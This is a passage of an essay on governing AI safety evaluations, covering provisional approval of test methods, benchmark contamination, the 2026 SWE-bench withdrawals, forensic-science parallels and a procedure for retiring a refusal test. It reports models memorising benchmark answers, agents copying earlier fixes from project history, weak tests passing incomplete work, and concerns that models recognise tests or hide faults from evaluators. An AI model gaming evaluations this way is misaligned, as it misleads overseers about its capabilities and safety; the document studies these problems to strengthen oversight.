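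An official list of approved methods could also keep old ones in use. A list that included the easier refusal tests in HELM Safety, for example, would let a developer satisfy the regulator with tests that almost every model passes. Developers might train their models to do well on the listed tests. A new test that caught more of the dangerous models would have to wait for approval, as sound new methods do under *Frye*.

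Validation can also be slow. By the rule of three, researchers would need to run a test on about 60 faulty models, and catch them all, to show that it misses fewer than 5%. Someone would have to train those models and make sure that their faults differ in useful ways. Leading companies release a model about every two months, so the study might cover a generation that nobody uses any more. Researchers could reduce this delay by validating a method once and repeating only a small part of the study for each later model. This would work least well for dangers that change as models improve, such as a model's ability to recognise a test.

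Strict approval could also leave the worst dangers untested, depending on what the law requires when no approved method exists. If the law bans the release of untested models, as medicines regulators do with drugs, release is delayed until there is a method. If it only requires developers to use approved tests, they release the model without testing for that danger. The second rule would be dangerous for loss of control, where public tests are few and new. A regulator that prefers this rule should at least let developers run unapproved tests and require them to report the results.

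No one approves the methods used in OpenAI's external testing. In its description of this testing, OpenAI says it asks outside teams to apply their own methods to questions about dangerous capabilities. For GPT-5, these included deception, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. Using their own methods helps teams find problems that a standard test would miss, but readers have to judge each method separately, often with little evidence about how frequently it fails.

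### Provisional approval

A regulator could avoid both extremes by approving a method temporarily and only for certain decisions. Mukundan and colleagues offer a useful principle for choosing those decisions. An institution can act despite uncertainty if its action would be justified across the full range of values that the evidence allows. Otherwise, it needs better evidence or a more cautious action.

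Suppose that ten of every 100 models are dangerous and that the developer's list never flags a safe model. Nobody has validated the list, but experts agree that it catches between 10% and 90% of dangerous models. In the worst case, it flags only one dangerous model, so nine of the 99 models that pass are dangerous, or about 9%. In the best case, it flags nine, so one of the 91 that pass is dangerous, or about 1%.

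Suppose a regulator would accept a 10% chance of danger for a trial with a few hundred vetted customers, but only a 2% chance for a public release. After a pass, the chance of danger could be as high as 9%, which is low enough for the trial but too high for the public release. The regulator could approve the list for trials while the developer ran a validation study. If the study showed that the list caught at least 82% of dangerous models, the chance of danger after a pass would fall below 2%, and the regulator could extend the approval to public releases.

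A provisional approval for the 520 requests might include these terms:

- **Permitted use:** deciding whether to begin a monitored trial with vetted customers, and checking for broken refusals after an update.
- **Excluded use:** supporting a public release, or removing the content filter.
- **Known limits:** English only, single requests, no estimate of the false negative rate.
- **Missing evidence:** a study with deliberately faulty models, run by people who did not write the list.
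- **Expiry:** six months, unless the regulator has seen the study.

Without an expiry date, the developer has little reason to pay for a study that might show its test to be useless. Temporary approval can also become permanent through habit, especially if other companies adopt the test. An approval that ends automatically puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the method, much as Rule 702 puts it on the party that offers an expert.

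The regulator could also treat passes and failures differently, because an unvalidated test is much safer as a reason to add precautions than as a reason to remove them. Suppose developers monitor all 100 models they release, ten of which are dangerous, and a new test catches only two of the ten. If developers use the test only to hold back models that fail, two fewer dangerous models reach the public. If they also stop monitoring every model that passes, eight dangerous models are released with no monitoring, and the public may be worse off than without the test.

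This approach gives developers a good reason not to run unvalidated tests, because failing one can delay a release but passing one brings no benefit. The regulator could avoid this by choosing the tests itself or by leaving the choice to an evaluator that the developer did not select. It should also let developers challenge a failure by showing that the test flags models known to be safe. Otherwise, a test with many false positives could delay the release of safe models for months.

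Provisional approval also needs people who can set sensible limits. In the example, the experts agreed on a range of 10% to 90%, but experts might have no basis for setting one. A test for a new danger, with no positive controls and no record of use, may deserve only experimental status. Evaluators could run it and publish the results, but a developer could not cite a pass as evidence of safety.

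No regulator has yet tried this with AI evaluations, so nobody knows whether officials would enforce the limits once a popular product depended on them. It still seems better than the two simpler policies, because developers could use imperfect tests while researchers improved them, and everyone would know which conclusions a pass does not support. California's agency must publish its criteria by 2028 and could use them to adopt this approach, asking each applicant to state the evidence, limits and expiry date for every method on its list.

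## Withdrawing a method that has failed

An approval that expires makes a regulator review the test on a fixed date, but the test can fail before then. Suppose a validation study shows that the developer's list of 520 requests identifies 82% of dangerous models, and the regulator approves it for screening public releases. A contractor then posts the list online, and it ends up in the training data for the developer's next model. That model may refuse all 520 requests only because it has seen them before, so the study's error rate no longer applies, even though the study was sound.

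### How a sound test stops working

Leaks are hard to prevent when a benchmark uses public material. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced the set of 500 programming problems, warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older programming benchmarks. Models did better on problems that resembled their training data than on others, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Familiar problems may also be easier, so leaks may not explain the whole gap.

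Models also reach a test's ceiling, as they have on most of the refusal tests in HELM Safety. A perfect score on a test of a dangerous skill is still informative, but the developer can no longer use the test to argue that its model lacks the skill. Anthropic had this problem when Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests.

Other faults appear only when more capable models exploit them. Researchers at Northwestern University gave AI agents 112 real security bugs to repair, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). One agent searched the project's history, found an earlier fix for a related bug and reproduced it almost line for line. This shows little about whether the agent could repair a new bug, though a human programmer might sensibly do the same. Another agent wrote a correct fix and added its own test, which clashed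 with the official test file, so the benchmark marked the fix as a failure. The researchers also reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets for this kind of work, and each of the five built for AI agents had at least one of the nine weaknesses they looked for.

### Why AI benchmarks outlive their critics

No precedent requires AI developers to keep using an old benchmark, as one may require a judge to follow an old ruling. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) suggests three other reasons why researchers keep using tests they know to be flawed. First, academics benefit when their benchmarks are cited and publicly used, and companies want to show that their latest product beats its rivals. Second, a narrow, careful benchmark is much harder to build than a well-publicised one that models will soon master, and has no more impact in the short term. Third, tests that seem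 to measure general intelligence attract attention from the public, the media and investors. Saxon and colleagues want a separate profession to build the tests, as specialist firms now build microscopes for biologists.

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues add in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) that a new benchmark breaks a leaderboard's sequence of scores and can undermine a company's earlier claims. The people who built the old benchmark may also defend it to protect their reputations.

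The history of CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, shows how useful old scores can be to a developer. The test, published in 2020, contains 1,508 pairs of sentences. In a typical pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other is nearly identical but names a different group. A model counts as biased if it tends to assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined CrowS-Pairs and three similar benchmarks in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. They found pairs that expressed no clear stereotype and pairs that differed in more than the group named, so a difference in probability was often hard to interpret.

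Meta still used CrowS-Pairs in its 2023 paper on the language model LLaMA. Scores for two older models were already available, so Meta only had to test its own model to make a comparison. LLaMA scored 66.6 and GPT-3 scored 67.2, where lower is better, and Meta concluded that its model did slightly better. The difference is about nine pairs of sentences, far too few to support a conclusion even if every pair had been sound. Google reported CrowS-Pairs scores for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, three years after the critique.

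Regulation may keep benchmarks in use even longer. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications critical of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 and found that more than half had appeared since 2023. Over the same period, lawmakers began to rely on benchmarks. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, benchmarks are expected to help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Once a benchmark result determines which companies have extra legal duties, a company that benefits from the old test has a reason to resist a new one.

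Continuing to use a method that has failed isn't always a mistake. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, contain errors. A developer can probably tolerate that error rate when comparing two models whose scores are 30 points apart. But the same researchers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, and a developer should not use those questions to judge whether a model knows enough about viruses to be dangerous.

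### A framework for retiring benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues propose the most complete procedure for withdrawing a benchmark. They list seven grounds:

| Ground | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer show improvement. |
| Contamination | Models have memorised questions or answers. |
| Statistical bias | A model can do well by always giving the most common answer. |
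| Annotation errors | Too many items have wrong answers or labels. |
| Obsolete task | The task no longer matters or is effectively solved, such as unscrambling words as a test of reasoning. |
| Failed assumptions | The test simplifies the real task too much, for example by asking a model to find one fact when users need it to combine several. |
| Semantic drift | Words or social conventions have changed since the designers wrote the items. |

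The list gives no thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues want the grounds to work like case law, with each withdrawal guiding later ones. This is flexible, but a company that likes a benchmark can always argue that a 10% rate of wrong answers is acceptable. A regulator could avoid the argument by setting a threshold for each use when it approves a method.

The procedure starts with an assessment, followed by a written report and notification. Partial withdrawal often suits a benchmark with leaked or mislabelled items, but an obsolete task usually requires complete withdrawal. The benchmark's designers would normally start the process, but a government agency, an industry body or a public-interest group could do so if the designers refused or had abandoned the benchmark. Independent experts would review the decision, and the designers could appeal and offer a corrected version.

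The report would identify the affected version, give evidence of the fault, name an alternative and explain how to interpret old results. The notice should appear wherever the designers first published the benchmark, much as a journal marks a retracted article. People who rely on the benchmark for critical decisions should also be notified directly. In the European Union, the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI, would set a deadline by which developers must update the public documents for models they sell.

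Two sample withdrawal notices, based on real faults but with invented issuers and dates, give users three and six months' warning before taking effect. These periods are reasonable for an academic leaderboard but too long if developers are releasing dangerous models because they passed the test.

Effective November 2025, the six-month notice retires the original SWE-bench and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified three months after that date.

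### The SWE-bench withdrawals of 2026

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to fix flaws in the original SWE-bench. In 2024, 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the original problems, and OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of those problems. It published the developers' judgements on each problem, so outsiders could check what it had removed and why. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI also used SWE-bench as one of several tests of how well a model could act autonomously.

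On 23 February 2026, 18 months after the launch of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two warning signs. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not ask for, but the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month improvement in the best score. Memorisation could therefore hide or imitate a gain of that size, although this doesn't show that it caused the improvement.

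OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked whether it had done so in the strongest cases. The audit also found that many tests rejected correct solutions.

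OpenAI asked other developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark too, and to use SWE-bench Pro until something better was available. OpenAI had found fewer leaks in SWE-bench Pro but had not yet audited its tests in the same way. The next day, an outside programmer who had checked 100 of SWE-bench Pro's problems published a warning against the switch.

Developers kept reporting scores anyway. In April, OpenAI gave a SWE-bench Pro score for GPT-5.5 with a note about evidence of memorisation. As Ganhotra reports, Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote covering SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version. These footnotes are better than no disclosure, but readers still can't tell how much memorisation raised the scores.

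Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from a project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that replacing it with another benchmark raised the index score of OpenAI's Codex tool, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76, moving it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

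In July, OpenAI retracted its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of the 731 public problems. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher judged 200 of them broken. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each of the 286, and this review found 249 broken. The estimate of about 30% is based on these two results, which are 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 problems. Neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

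The faults also inflated scores. The best model passed 80.3% of the problems, or about 587. If 200 were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken problems, it passed at least 105. Some broken problems had weak tests that accepted incomplete fixes, and a model may have memorised others. Because the faults both raised and lowered scores, nobody can correct the 80.3% without knowing which problems are broken.

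Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish that information for either 2026 audit, although it had published its developers' judgements in 2024. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since its product did badly on SWE-bench Pro in at least one ranking. The evidence against the benchmark is strong, and Artificial Analysis dropped it before OpenAI did, but a company that sells models should let its rivals check its reasons for retiring a test. Ganhotra would require every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaks, any requirements hidden in its tests, and a second score on the cleaner problems.

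OpenAI named no replacement in July. Without a trusted public test, developers can turn to private ones. Ganhotra gives the example of Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI published no details of the benchmark's contents and no results for other companies' models. Outsiders can at least find the flaws in a public test, so withdrawing one without a replacement can leave readers worse informed.

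Organisations that track AI progress have responded differently. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, which CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* called a clearer signal. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still lists the older benchmark but labels it "Flawed". This is a sensible way to keep old results available for research, as long as people who copy the scores also copy the label.

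### How forensic scientists dealt with old cases

Retiring a benchmark stops people from using it for new decisions. When forensic methods have failed, forensic scientists have also had to decide what to do about past decisions that relied on them.

In 2016, the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended that courts stop admitting bite mark comparisons until researchers had met certain conditions, such as developing criteria for telling whether an injury was a human bite at all. This moratorium put the burden of proof back on the method's supporters. The recommendation followed a complaint made on behalf of Steven Chaney by the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The commission could not bind the courts. It also set out to find old convictions that might have depended on bite marks.

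In 2012, the FBI and the Justice Department began a much larger review of microscopic hair comparison, in which an examiner judges whether two hairs could have come from the same person. DNA tests had cleared several men convicted partly on this evidence. The agencies worked with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers to review cases from before 2000, and identified nearly 3,000 that might have involved a report or testimony by an FBI hair examiner.

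By March 2015, the reviewers had examined about 500 cases. In 268 trials, an examiner had given evidence against the defendant, and in 257 of them (96%) the testimony contained erroneous statements. For example, some examiners claimed that a hair could only have come from one person, or gave a probability that no data supported. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death. Of these, 33 had errors in their cases, and nine of the 33 had been executed.

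These figures do not show that 257 people were innocent, since other evidence may have proved their guilt. They also concern what examiners claimed, not how often the hairs matched. PCAST cites a separate 2002 FBI study in which DNA showed that nine of 80 hairs examiners had associated with a person came from someone else.

AI developers can learn from how the government handled the review. In an earlier review of FBI laboratory work, the findings had gone mostly to prosecutors, and many defendants never heard about them. This time, the Justice Department agreed to notify defendants and to offer DNA tests in some cases. In federal cases, it also agreed not to argue that a challenge had come too late. Outside organisations helped decide what counted as an error, so the laboratory did not judge its examiners' work alone.

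### A release that rested on a withdrawn test

The counterpart to an old conviction is a model that a developer released because of a test it has since withdrawn. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is an example. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists SWE-bench Verified as one of three tests of whether the model could help to improve AI systems. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), lists the same test among five behind the conclusion that the model "clearly lacks" a High level of this ability. A model at the High level would help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

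A reviewer can start by checking whether the conclusion still holds without the withdrawn test. In this case it probably does. The model card reports two other tests, one using OpenAI's own programming work and one using published AI research. On both, gpt-oss also did no better than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, neither of which OpenAI had rated High. But gpt-oss scored within two percentage points of o4-mini on the programming test, so the conclusion depends partly on how far o4-mini was from the threshold.

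The reviewer should then ask which way the fault could have moved the result. A score that was too low would matter most here, since OpenAI was arguing that the model lacked an ability. But SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, which can lower scores, and had also leaked, which can raise them, so the reviewer cannot assume that the old score was too low or too high.

OpenAI did not mention gpt-oss in either withdrawal announcement or name any past release it planned to re-examine. Its later safety tests include other measures of self-improvement, such as Monorepo-Bench and MLE-Bench for GPT-5.4. These help with new models but don't show whether earlier conclusions were right.

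A developer can usually re-examine a release more easily than a court can retry a case. If it has kept the model, it can run a better test on the same system. If the model fails, a developer that runs it on its own computers can add monitoring, restrict access or switch it off. But OpenAI released gpt-oss for anyone to download, and it cannot recall the copies. Before releasing a model this way, a developer should demand much stronger evidence that its tests are valid, because a later review can lead only to warnings and better defences.

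### A withdrawal procedure for the 520 requests

Before using the list, the developer should decide what results would make it stop using the list. To detect leaks, it could write 1,040 requests instead of 520, split them at random into a regular list and a private one, and keep the private list away from everybody who trains models. Suppose a new model gives no harmful answers on the regular list but five on the private one. If both lists were equally hard, the chance that all five would fall on the private list is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. That is enough to suspend the regular list while someone investigates.

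Other triggers for withdrawal could be a deliberately faulty model that passes the evaluation, a scoring error rate above an agreed limit, or real misuse by a method the list does not cover. The developer should repeat the test with faulty models for each new model generation, since faults may have become easier to hide.

Somebody must be responsible for deciding whether to withdraw a method. That person should not have written the list or be responsible for the release date, and should be able to suspend the list immediately. Outsiders need an address for reporting faults and a deadline by which they must receive an answer. If OpenAI had followed such a rule, it would have had to answer the early warning about SWE-bench Pro within weeks.

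The owner also needs protection from pressure to withdraw a sound method. A developer whose new model fails a test has a strong reason to find fault with the test. If the owner withdraws a test after a model fails it, an outside evaluator should confirm the fault, and the developer should publish the failing result and the reason for discarding it.

A notice should go to the regulator, customers who relied on the result and anyone else who uses the list. It should say which version failed, how the fault was found, which items it affects, and whether passes, failures or both are now unreliable. Long notice periods make sense for comparisons between products, but on the day a developer suspends the list, it should stop using passes as evidence of safety. An appeal can go ahead while the list is suspended.

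A replacement method needs its own validation study. The developer should run both the old and new tests on several old models to distinguish a real change in safety from an effect of changing the test. If no replacement is ready, the safety claim again lacks sufficient evidence, and the developer must rely on a restricted trial or other precautions.

Finally, the developer should search its records for every decision that depended on the list. Which ones it must review depends on the fault:

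| Fault | Past decisions to review |
|---|---|
| The requests leaked into training data | Releases of models trained after the leak |
| The script counted empty replies as refusals | Releases that relied on results from that version of the script |
| The list misses a newly discovered kind of misuse | Releases of every model that people can still use |

Suppose again that ten in 100 models are dangerous and the list never flags a safe one. If a leak cuts the catch rate from 82% to 20%, only two of the ten fail, and eight of the 98 that pass are dangerous, or about 8%. The regulator's limit is 2% for public release and 10% for a monitored trial, so models trained after the leak should go back to the trial until they pass a better test. Models trained before the leak can stay on sale, provided the developer's records show which ones they are.
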